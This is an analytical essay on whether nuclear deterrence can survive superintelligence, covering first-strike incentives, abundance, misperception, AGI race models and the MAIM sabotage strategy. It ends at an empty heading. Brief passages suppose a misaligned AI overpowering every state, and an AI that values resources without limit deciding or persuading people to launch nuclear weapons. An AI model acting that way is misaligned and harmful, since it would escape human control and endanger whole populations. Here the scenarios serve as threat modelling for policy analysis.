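Slow adoption protects deterrence most against missile defence, because a shield against a large arsenal needs thousands of interceptors and years of launches, and rivals can follow most of the work. It also protects submarines well as long as finding them requires new sensors in the water. It protects truck-mounted missiles less, because better analysis of existing satellite images might be enough to find them. It gives silos almost no protection, since the missiles to attack them already exist. It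 also does little to protect command networks from hacking.

An attacker needs several of these capabilities at once, so it cannot strike until the slowest one is ready. A country that keeps submarines at sea benefits from this delay even if its trucks and networks suddenly become vulnerable. A country that relies on trucks and silos, as North Korea may, has much less time.

The risk of a sudden change is greatest if a state builds the hardware first and the software last. It could spend ten years building satellites to watch shipping, seabed sensors to guard its own coast, and interceptors to stop a few North Korean missiles. None of these would threaten Russia or China at first, but a better AI might then combine them into a force that could. Combining them might still take time, since Golden Dome's first stage mainly links existing equipment and will take until 2028. But much of that time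 is for the kind of software and coordination work that a superintelligence might do quickly. A defender would therefore have to judge a rival's sensors and interceptors by what they could do with much better software.

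## Abundance as a reason not to gamble on a first strike

A state able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike would still need a reason to do so. Some writers on AI expect that reason to weaken as AI makes countries richer. If every major power could soon be many times wealthier than today, conquering a rival would add little to what its people already had, while a failed strike could destroy nearly all of it. This weaker motive could restrain a leader even if AI had solved every technical problem of finding and destroying the rival's weapons.

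### A smaller share of a much larger total

Eric Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* states the idea most fully, though it discusses conflict over resources in general, not nuclear strikes. Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, where one gains only what the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to take most of the increase. If it grows a thousandfold, a party that started with half becomes 1,000 times richer by keeping half and 1,800 times richer by taking 90 per cent. Drexler argues that this difference looks small from the party's current position, and that trying for the larger share risks a war that could destroy everything.

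In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought apply the same reasoning to the United States and China. They expect the two countries to compete by default, and perhaps to sabotage each other. But if cooperation would bring the world safely to abundance, a smaller share of that world could be worth more than either country should expect to get by trying to win.

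In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo adds that peace could become more valuable the longer it lasts. The interview is about AI 2040: Plan A, the US–Chinese agreement to slow AI that his AI Futures Project recommends. Both countries would have more reason to keep the agreement each year it held, because a breakdown would set their economies back further.

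Anyone who wants the full case against a nuclear first strike has to assemble it from these parts.

### How sure a rich attacker would have to be

By the earlier formula, a strike makes sense only if its chance of success is above *p*\* = (*P* + *D*) / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of victory, *P* the value of peace and *D* the damage from failure. The largest chance of failure that a leader could accept is therefore

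1 − *p*\* = (*W* − *P*) / (*W* + *D*).

Suppose again that victory is worth 100 and failure −1,000. If abundance raises the value of peace from 50 to 95, the acceptable chance of failure falls tenfold, from about 4.5 per cent to 0.45 per cent. An attacker facing ten submarines would then need about a 99.95 per cent chance of sinking each one, up from 99.5 per cent. If abundance also raised the damage from failure to 10,000, the acceptable chance of failure would fall to about 0.05 per cent.

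A higher threshold does not stop a leader who is certain of success, because a strike that cannot fail is justified if victory is even slightly better than peace. But abundance also makes the drawbacks of winning matter more. If victory would be worth 100 without them, they must reduce its value by more than 50 to deter that leader when peace is worth 50, but any reduction above 5 is enough when peace is worth 95. The drawbacks might include lost trade, public revulsion, fallout over allies, and the difficulty of governing a hostile country of a billion people. This version of the argument is especially useful to sceptics because it doesn't rely on doubt about whether the strike would work.

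### How quickly wealth loses its value

The calculation assumes diminishing returns to wealth: an extra dollar matters less the more someone already has. The index of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra wealth falls. At an index of 0, twice the wealth is twice as good. At 1, the logarithmic scale that Drexler uses, every doubling of wealth adds the same value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the index for most people is above 1, and that 1.4 is the figure used in US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis.

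The table shows how much the index matters for two hypothetical rivals who are equally rich. In peace, each keeps half of their combined wealth. A successful strike gives the attacker all of it, and a failed strike leaves the attacker with 1 per cent of its current wealth.

| Index of risk aversion | Acceptable chance of failure today | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 5.7% |
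| 1.4 | 4.4% | 0.24% |

With an index of 1.4, growth cuts the risk of failure an attacker will accept by a factor of about 18. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, growth only about halves that risk. Doubling its wealth by conquest is worth as much to a rich state as to a poor one on this scale, so growth discourages an attack only by giving the state more to lose.

Drexler recognises this problem with the logarithmic scale. He replies that someone who receives $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that to $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. That is plausible for a leader looking forward to abundance, but one who had lived with it for ten years might care more about the second doubling. Abundance may therefore restrain leaders most before it arrives.

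The table also assumes that a failed strike would destroy the abundance. A state 1,000 times as rich as today that lost 99 per cent of its wealth would still be ten times as rich as today. If failure always destroyed 99 per cent of the attacker's wealth, growth would make no difference, and both columns of the table would be the same. Robot factories might also repair the damage quickly. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a 99 per cent loss in less than seven years.

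The argument therefore depends heavily on losses that growth can't repair, above all deaths. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people become much more willing to pay for longer lives as they get richer. If so, richer people should fear nuclear retaliation more, even if robots could rebuild their cities.

Evidence that wealth makes people peaceful is suggestive at best. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research linking higher incomes to a lower likelihood of war. But rich countries also tend to be democracies that trade with one another, which could explain the link, and Europe was rich by the standards of its time when it went to war in 1914.

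*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) draws on ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. As the sum grows, players reject low offers less often, and proposers tend to offer a smaller share. The paper infers that wealth promotes cooperation, because a given sum matters less to a rich player. But by the same logic, rich players should be more willing to punish an unfair offer at their own expense, which would be dangerous in a dispute between nuclear powers.

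A more basic difficulty is that the leaders of nuclear powers can already have almost anything money buys, so if material comfort were enough to satisfy them, it already would have. President Putin had plenty of it when he invaded Ukraine. Abundance would have to discourage a first strike mainly through its effect on ordinary citizens, whose lives it could transform, and it would restrain leaders only as far as they had to respect those citizens' wishes.

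### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article by Ben Walker based on a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes one way it might have turned its monopoly into lasting control, which was to threaten a first strike to stop the Soviet nuclear programme and carry out the threat if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann supported such a policy, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, supported it at times.

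The other way was to bargain, and in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and stopped members of the UN Security Council from vetoing penalties for cheating. Stalin refused because the Western powers could easily have outvoted him.

According to Walker, America held back because bombing 20 Soviet cities would have done incalculable human and moral harm, the public might not have supported it, and it would have been hugely expensive. Winter-Levy also pointed to public opinion as a reason. Most of these drawbacks would have remained even if the strike had succeeded, so the episode supports the view that a government may turn down a victory it could have. It is weaker support for the abundance argument, since neither Walker nor Winter-Levy gives America's wealth as the reason.

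Victory was not assured either. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about the same chapter, one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany. The reader added that it had a good air force and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another commenter thought that the United States would probably have refused even a 50 per cent chance of dominating the world if failure meant its own destruction. If the odds were as bad as these readers suggest, America's restraint is little evidence of what it would have done with a strike that was likely to work.

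A future attacker might also have a much less destructive weapon. Walker asks readers to imagine a country that could disarm every other at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Pimpale's accurate missiles with very small warheads would partly achieve this. The moral and political reasons that held the United States back would then be weaker, and might no longer outweigh the slight advantage of victory over a prosperous peace. The precedent is therefore reassuring about a strike that would kill millions, but offers very little reassurance about one that would kill almost nobody.

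### Leaders who want rank or ideological victory

Even if growth makes everyone rich, only one country can be in first place. Drexler accepts that some goods are positional, meaning their value depends on having more than other people. He thinks vast wealth would ease this problem, since everyone could live well despite great inequality, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic".

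Suppose a leader gives equal weight to wealth and rank. A rich peace is worth 95 out of 100 to him in wealth but only 50 in rank, because he has to share the top position with a rival. Peace is worth 72.5 overall, so he could accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a first strike fails. That is more than five times the chance a leader who cared only about wealth could accept. Abundance would not affect the choice of a leader who cared only about rank.

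A leader who wants one religion or political system to prevail everywhere is even harder to satisfy. He may count a rival's growing wealth as a loss, because it strengthens a system he wants to end. Drexler himself thinks war began as competition for land's resources, but that its causes have since become largely independent of that competition. Old grievances could therefore persist even after scarcity ends.

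Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the hardest person to persuade is a president or AI company chief who might hope to become a global dictator. He replies that even this person can't count on succeeding, because someone else might win the power struggle at home, or the attempt might end in assassination or nuclear war. This argument relies on uncertainty rather than abundance, so it would do little to persuade a ruler who was already secure at home and confident that he could disarm his rivals.

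### States that want everything in space

Some goals have no obvious point at which more resources stop being useful. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that spacecraft could in principle reach some 10 billion galaxies. It also suggests that whoever settled a star system first might be able to hold it indefinitely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances.

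A state that wanted as much of this as possible would have a risk-aversion index of 0, as in the first row of the table. If peace gave it half of everything and a failed strike left it with nothing, it would strike whenever its chance of success was above 50 per cent. If peace gave it only a fifth, it would strike at anything above 20 per cent. It would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources and a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the United States and China to prefer the guaranteed share.

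Even so, such a state might not hurry to attack. Reaching most of those galaxies would take about 30 billion years, so it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few decades for better odds, unless a rival used the time to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how a country that was temporarily ahead could take the Solar System's resources first and come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. They compare this to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours.

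Few governments act as if they valued resources without limit. Walker observes that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, but that an AI need not be. This case therefore matters most if an AI that values resources without limit decides whether to launch, or persuades the people who decide.

### Economies that no longer need their citizens

Abundance restrains a leader through his citizens only if he has some reason to care about them. Kokotajlo points out that people get political power not only from voting but also from doing the work, serving in the armed forces and being able to move abroad if they are unhappy. In the Plan A scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. If AI did nearly all the work and nothing was done to protect people's influence, citizens would become "mouths to feed", and governments would have less incentive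 to look after them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument about society as a whole.

This indifference lowers *D* in the formula. A retaliatory strike on cities would no longer cripple the economy or the army if both ran on machines kept elsewhere. The table shows how high a risk of failure a leader could accept if victory is still worth 100.

| Damage the leader sees in failure | Peace worth 50 | Peace worth 95 |
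|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |

Abundance makes even a callous leader ten times more cautious if he values what peace brings. But indifference to the damage from a failed strike could cancel the whole effect. A leader in a rich country who counted that damage as zero would accept slightly more risk than a leader in a poorer country who counted it as 1,000.

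Democratic institutions could keep leaders dependent on their people, and Plan A includes a citizens' dividend and tools to help voters oversee politicians. But if machines had replaced citizens as the source of a leader's power, a retaliating state could aim its surviving missiles at data centres, which are easy to find and can't move. 80,000 Hours estimates that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power. Targeting them would restore much of the deterrent, unless the leader had dispersed the machines or kept spares underground.

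### A rich peace that might not last

Leaders have to forecast the value of peace, and they will lower their forecast if they distrust their rival. Suppose a rich peace is worth 95 as long as it lasts, but leaders see about a 4 per cent chance that the rival will later attack and inflict damage of 1,000. The expected value of peace then falls to 50, which cancels everything that abundance had added.

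Promises to share the wealth may not remove the distrust. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever built superintelligence first would share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. But the winner would no longer have any incentive to share, so the agreement would have to be binding. Drexler believes that very unequal countries could still be secure from one another, but he leaves a full defence of this for later work.

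The abundance argument holds only if submarines and decoys keep pace with sensors and interceptors, because growth also pays for weapons. An economy 1,000 times as large could afford far more of all four. If the sensors and interceptors improved faster, each country's prosperity would give the other a reason to expect an attack.

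## Fear of a disarming strike as a danger in itself

A government whose missiles are safe could still start a war if its leaders wrongly expect to lose them to a disarming strike. The arguments that deterrence would survive superintelligence mostly concern what an attacker could do, know or want, but the threatened government also has to believe those arguments.

### What leaders believe about AI

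Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, wrote about preventing attacks on AI projects in the September 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND. He argues that the speed of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. The editors describe this as a distinction between strategic reality and strategic perception, and they apply it to nuclear weapons. They write that a state might attack because it fears a rival is close to achieving an AI-enabled disarming strike, even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. Mueller cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

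AI is easy to misjudge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had broken into its systems, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. Mueller adds that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, and that the American government has relatively little say.

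Leaders can also be too complacent. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. Mueller notes that wars between states are rare even though hatred between them is common. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. The risk may therefore be greatest when leaders have begun to take superintelligence seriously but have not yet learned what it can't do.

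### How fear lowers the required confidence

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state's leaders may feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if they believe a rival's AI could soon neutralise their nuclear deterrent. He thinks the Cold War offers limited reassurance, because it became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and talks between the two militaries, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

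The earlier formula for the confidence an attacker needs, *p*\* = (*P* + *D*) / (*W* + *D*), shows how large the effect could be. With victory worth 100, peace worth 50 and a failed strike bringing a loss of 1,000, a state needs to be about 95.5 per cent sure of success. If it expects a rival to dominate it, so that the status quo is worth −200, the figure falls to 800/1,100, or about 73 per cent, without any change in either side's weapons.

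The state doesn't have to be certain of domination for this to happen. If it considers domination as bad as a failed strike and puts the chance of domination at *q*, the required confidence is 95.5 per cent multiplied by (1 − *q*). The required confidence falls to 73 per cent when *q* is 24 per cent, and to 48 per cent when *q* is 50 per cent.

Even 73 per cent is a high threshold for the states most likely to be afraid. A state that fears domination is usually behind in AI, so it has little chance of disarming its rival. If it gave its strike a 5 per cent chance of success, it would have to be about 95 per cent sure of being dominated before striking made sense. Fear seems more dangerous in a state that is ahead but expects to lose its lead, because its strike has a better chance of working. It is also dangerous in a state that has a smaller option, such as attacking its rival's data centres.

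Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see the rival's AI improving explosively.

### Two frightened governments in a crisis

James Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear, in which each side is tempted to strike because it expects the other to. Such fear is most likely in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. A leader in that position may have no hope of victory and strike only to suffer less.

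Suppose that a state values peace at 50 and would suffer damage of 1,000 if it waited and the enemy attacked first. Striking first would destroy some of the enemy's weapons and so reduce the damage to *d*. Striking first looks better than waiting once the chance of an enemy attack is above (50 + *d*) / 1,050.

| Damage after striking first | Chance of enemy attack at which striking looks better |
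|---|---|
| 1,000 | Never |
| 800 | Above 81% |
| 400 | Above 43% |
| 100 | Above 14% |

Fear of an attack can't justify striking first if the enemy's forces are so safe that a first strike wouldn't reduce the damage. But if AI allowed a first strike to prevent most of the damage, even a modest suspicion that the enemy was about to attack would be enough to justify one, although it would still fall well short of disarming the enemy. AI could therefore make crises more dangerous long before it made victory possible. Each government also knows that the other is weighing whether to strike first, which gives it another reason to expect an attack.

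The damage figures are also beliefs, so a government that wrongly thinks a first strike would save most of its cities will feel the same pressure to strike as one that is right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's weapons may undermine deterrence. A state that fears this moves towards hair-trigger alert and has to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Its rival sees missiles ready to launch and has more reason to be afraid.

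Fearon's answer is to make second-strike forces harder to destroy. He expects threatened states to do this by building more and better weapons, and he thinks it can work. But he warns that this arms racing would be expensive and could create new dangers. Some of the additions would reassure both sides, since a state whose missile trucks are hard to find has less need to fire early. A larger force of accurate missiles is also harder to wipe out, but it could alarm the rival because it is better at destroying the rival's silos.

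### The ambiguous years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the collection that the most dangerous time is the "ambiguous interim" before AGI arrives. During this period, states can't tell what their rivals' AI can do or how those rivals intend to use it, so they assume the worst. Attacking early can then seem safer than facing a stronger enemy later. She compares the period to 1945–62, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

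Kreps would therefore like AGI to arrive sooner and more openly. Governments would need enough test results and information about the size of training runs to follow one another's progress, though companies could keep their designs secret. She thinks AGI could later help leaders by simulating how a rival would interpret a threat or a troop movement.

Brundage disagrees about speed. He thinks fierce competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, and rapid change makes crises likely. Fearon also finds it plausible that a shorter path to AGI would raise the risk of panicked responses. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too long. If AGI arrives sooner, states will have less time to misjudge one another, but also less time to protect their weapons.

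Her argument has a further difficulty with nuclear forces, because doubt about whether a disarming strike would work restrains attackers as well as frightening defenders. More openness would calm the defender only if the truth were reassuring. If it revealed that a rival was two years from being able to find every submarine, the defender would have a strong reason to act within those two years. Better information also doesn't fully explain why the years after 1962 were calmer, since both superpowers were building submarines and silos that could survive an attack.

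### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) formally models an AGI race in which two states each choose when to deploy. It suggests that fear of coming second could outweigh even the fear of extinction. The disaster in the model is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, and there is no nuclear war.

The state that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* its AGI is safe and produces benefits worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise the AGI ruins both states, at a cost to each of *R* (Tan's own symbol is *D*). The expected payoffs are:

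- for the first state, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*R* − *I*
- for the second state, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*R*

The expected cost of ruin is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out when comparing the two. Going first is better if *V* is above *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]. But the first state expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*R*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]. When *V* lies between these two values, the states are in what Tan calls the "suicide region". Each would rather deploy than let the other do so, though deploying makes it worse off than if neither had.

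Suppose *I* is 10, *R* is 1,000, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and the second state gets nothing. The suicide region covers benefits from 20 to 1,020. If the benefits are worth 500, the first state expects to lose 260 and the second 500. Doubling *R*, the harm from ruin, extends the region to 2,020 but leaves its lower end at 20, so a worse catastrophe would not slow the race.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect to survive as long as its threat to retaliate is credible, so the damage from a nuclear war counts only against striking. With the same figures, and with *π* now the chance that a first strike works, a strike is justified only if the prize is worth more than 1,020, and that minimum rises as war becomes more destructive. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for policymakers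 and concludes that mutual assured destruction no longer deters once the winner's advantage is total.

That conclusion takes Aschenbrenner's claim for granted. Tan sets *S* close to zero because he assumes that the first state's AGI would dominate the second state in every field, including the military. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough, because domination may also require a large lead.

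If nuclear retaliation survives, the second state keeps its territory and its government, and *S* is above zero. That alone doesn't close the suicide region. With the figures above, closing it would require the second state to receive 49.5 per cent of the benefits of AI, and a nuclear arsenal can't guarantee that share. The risk of ruin from misaligned AI would also remain, because missiles can't protect a state from it.

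Surviving retaliation has a larger effect if the states can also choose to hold back. If both do, each gets zero, which is much better than losing 260. Deploying makes sense only if a state thinks its rival would probably deploy if it held back. With benefits worth 500, it would need to put that chance above 52 per cent if the second state gets nothing, above 74 per cent if it gets a quarter, and above 90 per cent if it gets 40 per cent. Tan leaves this choice out by treating the rival's acceleration as given. He cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

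The belief that deterrence will survive superintelligence could make restraint much easier, because each side would have less to fear from coming second. But if both sides believed the winner would dominate, they might race even if that belief was false.

### Reassurance and its price

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks for ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is hard to believe because the United States would be much stronger when the time came to keep it, and might have different leaders. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

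Complete trust may be unnecessary, however. A rival may doubt that domination is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would use it. If the rival gave each an even chance, it would put the overall chance of domination at 12.5 per cent. Halving only the last of these would raise the confidence the rival needed for a strike from about 84 to 89 per cent.

| Measure | Proposed by | How it could reduce fear | Cost or weakness |
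|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that are harder to destroy | Fearon | An enemy strike would achieve less | High cost, and a rival may see new missiles as a threat |
| More sober official claims about AGI | Mueller | Rivals would be less likely to believe in imaginary weapons | Almost free, but companies have a louder voice |
| Open data on AI progress | Kreps | Rivals could see that no breakthrough was near | Reveals secrets, and the other side may hide its own work |
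| Regular talks on AI | Patell and Guest | Rivals would learn more about American aims | Cheap, and therefore weak evidence |
| Consulting Congress before a first strike | Patell and Guest | A president could not easily attack alone | Less freedom to act, and a badly worded law might miss a short attack by machines |
| American AI chips in another country | Patell and Guest | The host could seize or destroy them if America attacked | Loss of control over valuable chips, which America might take back by force |
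| Weapons that fire only in response to aggression | Patell and Guest | America could not use them to strike first | Needs technology that doesn't yet exist |

Some of these measures work against each other. Mueller notes that a state can't protect itself as fully as possible and also reassure its rival by staying vulnerable. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but make the rival better able to attack. Patell and Guest add that new rules for secret AI weapons might create the impression that such weapons were on the way. The United States accepted similar drawbacks during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

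Forces that are harder to destroy look like the best investment, because they protect a state whether or not its fears are justified. But they will calm its leaders only if the leaders trust them. A defender could test its submarines by having its own navy hunt them with the best AI available. A failed hunt would probably reassure the defender more than any promise from a rival, although the rival's AI might be better. The exercise would tie up ships that the navy needs elsewhere, and a successful hunt would give the government a new reason to be afraid.

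## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its dependence on nuclear deterrence

A state that fears a rival's AI project will undermine its nuclear deterrent could attack that project instead of waiting or launching a nuclear strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 as a strategy based on this option. They think the threat of sabotage could discourage every great power from racing towards superintelligence. But MAIM depends on nuclear deterrence in two ways that are hard to reconcile. States have the most reason to sabotage a rival if superintelligence would end mutual nuclear vulnerability, yet sabotage between nuclear powers is tolerably safe only while that vulnerability lasts.

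### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control might use new weapons to dominate them. If the rival lost control, the AI could overpower everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, later answered MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They add that American promises of restraint would not reassure Russia, for example.

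*Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned with deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. The paper argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It also says a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

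Possible responses form an escalation ladder. The lowest steps are spying and covert sabotage of training runs. The next are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets today. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground, most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

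Several measures would make accidental escalation less likely. States would tell one another which projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them, because a rival might see a fortified project as a bid for dominance. Inspections would help states distinguish such a bid from an ordinary commercial service. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM the linchpin of a wider strategy that also includes controlling the spread of advanced chips and keeping up in AI.

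Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD) because a state attacks before its rival's project is finished instead of retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only "for some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

States have often sabotaged foreign weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea probably could not reach the American mainland with one at the time. So these cases are weak evidence of what the United States and China would risk doing to each other.

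### The two roles of nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say that nuclear deterrence matters to the motive for sabotage. They write that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". That possibility could be enough to make a government want to stop a rival's project, even if it thought its deterrent would probably survive.

MAIM also seems to need nuclear deterrence to keep sabotage from becoming a general war, though this is an inference that Hendrycks and Khoja don't state. They object to critics who judge MAIM by the assumptions behind MAD, such as a secure second strike. They argue that a saboteur only has to disable the project, not retaliate for anything. But the state that has just lost its project may want to retaliate. If China wrecked American data centres, Washington's most obvious reason not to respond with an all-out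 attack would be that China could destroy American cities.

These two roles create a dilemma. If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, a state that loses the AI race can still protect its territory and government, so it has less reason to risk a war by attacking data centres. If deterrence does not survive, the leading state could eventually disarm anyone who threatened its project, and it is unclear what would restrain it.

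Even a secure arsenal can't deter a misaligned AI, and it does little to prevent a rival from gaining dominance by means short of nuclear war, such as cyberattacks. A government could therefore accept every argument that its deterrent will survive and still want to stop a rival's recursion. But if it fears loss of control, it has the same reason to stop its own. Delaney thinks this could help MAIM work. If China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own, and the United States would find it easier to accept a slowdown that applied to both.

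### Deterrence that holds now but may fail later

The rest of the dilemma can be avoided if nuclear deterrence holds today, while states are deciding whether to sabotage one another's AI projects, and fails only after one of them has superintelligence.

| What happens to nuclear deterrence | Why a lagging state might sabotage the leader | What limits the leader's response |
|---|---|---|
| It survives superintelligence | Fear of a misaligned AI, or of cyber and economic dominance | The lagging state's nuclear forces |
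| It holds until superintelligence, then fails | The same fears, and fear of being disarmed | The lagging state's nuclear forces, for the time being |
| It fails before the lagging state acts | The same fears, and fear of being disarmed | Very little |

Patell and Guest formally model the order of events in the middle row. One state must decide whether to start a preventive conflict without knowing how restrained its rival will be. If it holds back, the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, and then only the rival's own restraint protects the weaker state. The weaker state therefore has a strong reason to act early, and it can consistently rely on a deterrent that it expects to lose later.

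Whether sabotage is worth the risk depends on three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's finished superintelligence would dominate the lagging state, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents this, and *e* the chance that sabotage starts a nuclear war. If the lagging state considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, and ignores the other costs, sabotage makes sense when

*q* > *e* / (*e* + *s* − *es*).

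Suppose sabotage has an even chance of working. If it carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, a 2 per cent chance of domination is enough to justify it. The chance of domination has to be above 18 per cent if the risk of war is 10 per cent, and above 46 per cent if the risk is 30 per cent. A government might therefore order a covert cyberattack on a faint suspicion, but would need to think domination much more likely before bombing a data centre.

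The timing reply does depend on *e* staying low, and nuclear deterrence can protect the leader as well as the saboteur, because the leader can threaten nuclear retaliation for attacks on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The commenter who evidently helped write the MAIM paper calls such threats "effective hardening" and accepts that they are a plausible, though destabilising, way to escape MAIM.

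Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to argue that threats can deter without a precise red line. American generals have spoken of nuclear retaliation for major cyberattacks without saying exactly what would provoke it, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable argument for vague threats, but it weakens the case for MAIM, because if the policy deters cyberattacks on the grid, a similar one could deter cyberattacks on data centres.

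Fearon's comparison of nuclear crises to auctions suggests that the leading state would be more likely to give way than the saboteur. A lagging state that expects to be dominated thinks its survival is at stake, while the leader stands to lose an AI project and the hope of supremacy. It is also hard to believe that any president would start a nuclear war over a ruined training run in which nobody died. Nuclear retaliation for missiles landing on American soil is easier to believe, so MAIM looks much more credible on the lower steps of the escalation ladder than on the upper ones.

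The line between before and after superintelligence is also unlikely to be sharp. AI could make the leader better at finding and intercepting missiles well before the project was complete, which might weaken the lagging state's ability to retaliate. As the project neared completion, the lagging state would have more reason to attack it, but its nuclear forces would do less to restrain the leader's response. The lagging state would therefore be safest attacking early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

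A force that could disarm the lagging state would probably take years to build, so that state's deterrent would not disappear as soon as its rival built a superintelligence. But the leader could use the superintelligence to defend its computer networks much sooner. The lagging state might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after it had lost the ability to sabotage anything covertly.

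The deterrent might also survive because of sabotage. In the earlier example, a leader with a two-year AI lead finished its disarming force six months before its rival's decoy drones were ready. If sabotage had delayed the leader's AI by six months and the rival's AI had stayed on schedule, the drones would have been ready just in time. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay similarly counts the theft of model weights as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two sides. The question "why sabotage if deterrence will survive?" therefore assumes an outcome that may depend partly on whether anyone slows the leader down.

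Even so, a government that wants more time for its nuclear forces has safer options than sabotage. It can hide its missile trucks, send more submarines to sea and start building decoys. Sabotage becomes more attractive if those measures fail or time runs out. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Better-protected nuclear forces would make that choice less likely.

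### What a racing state would lose

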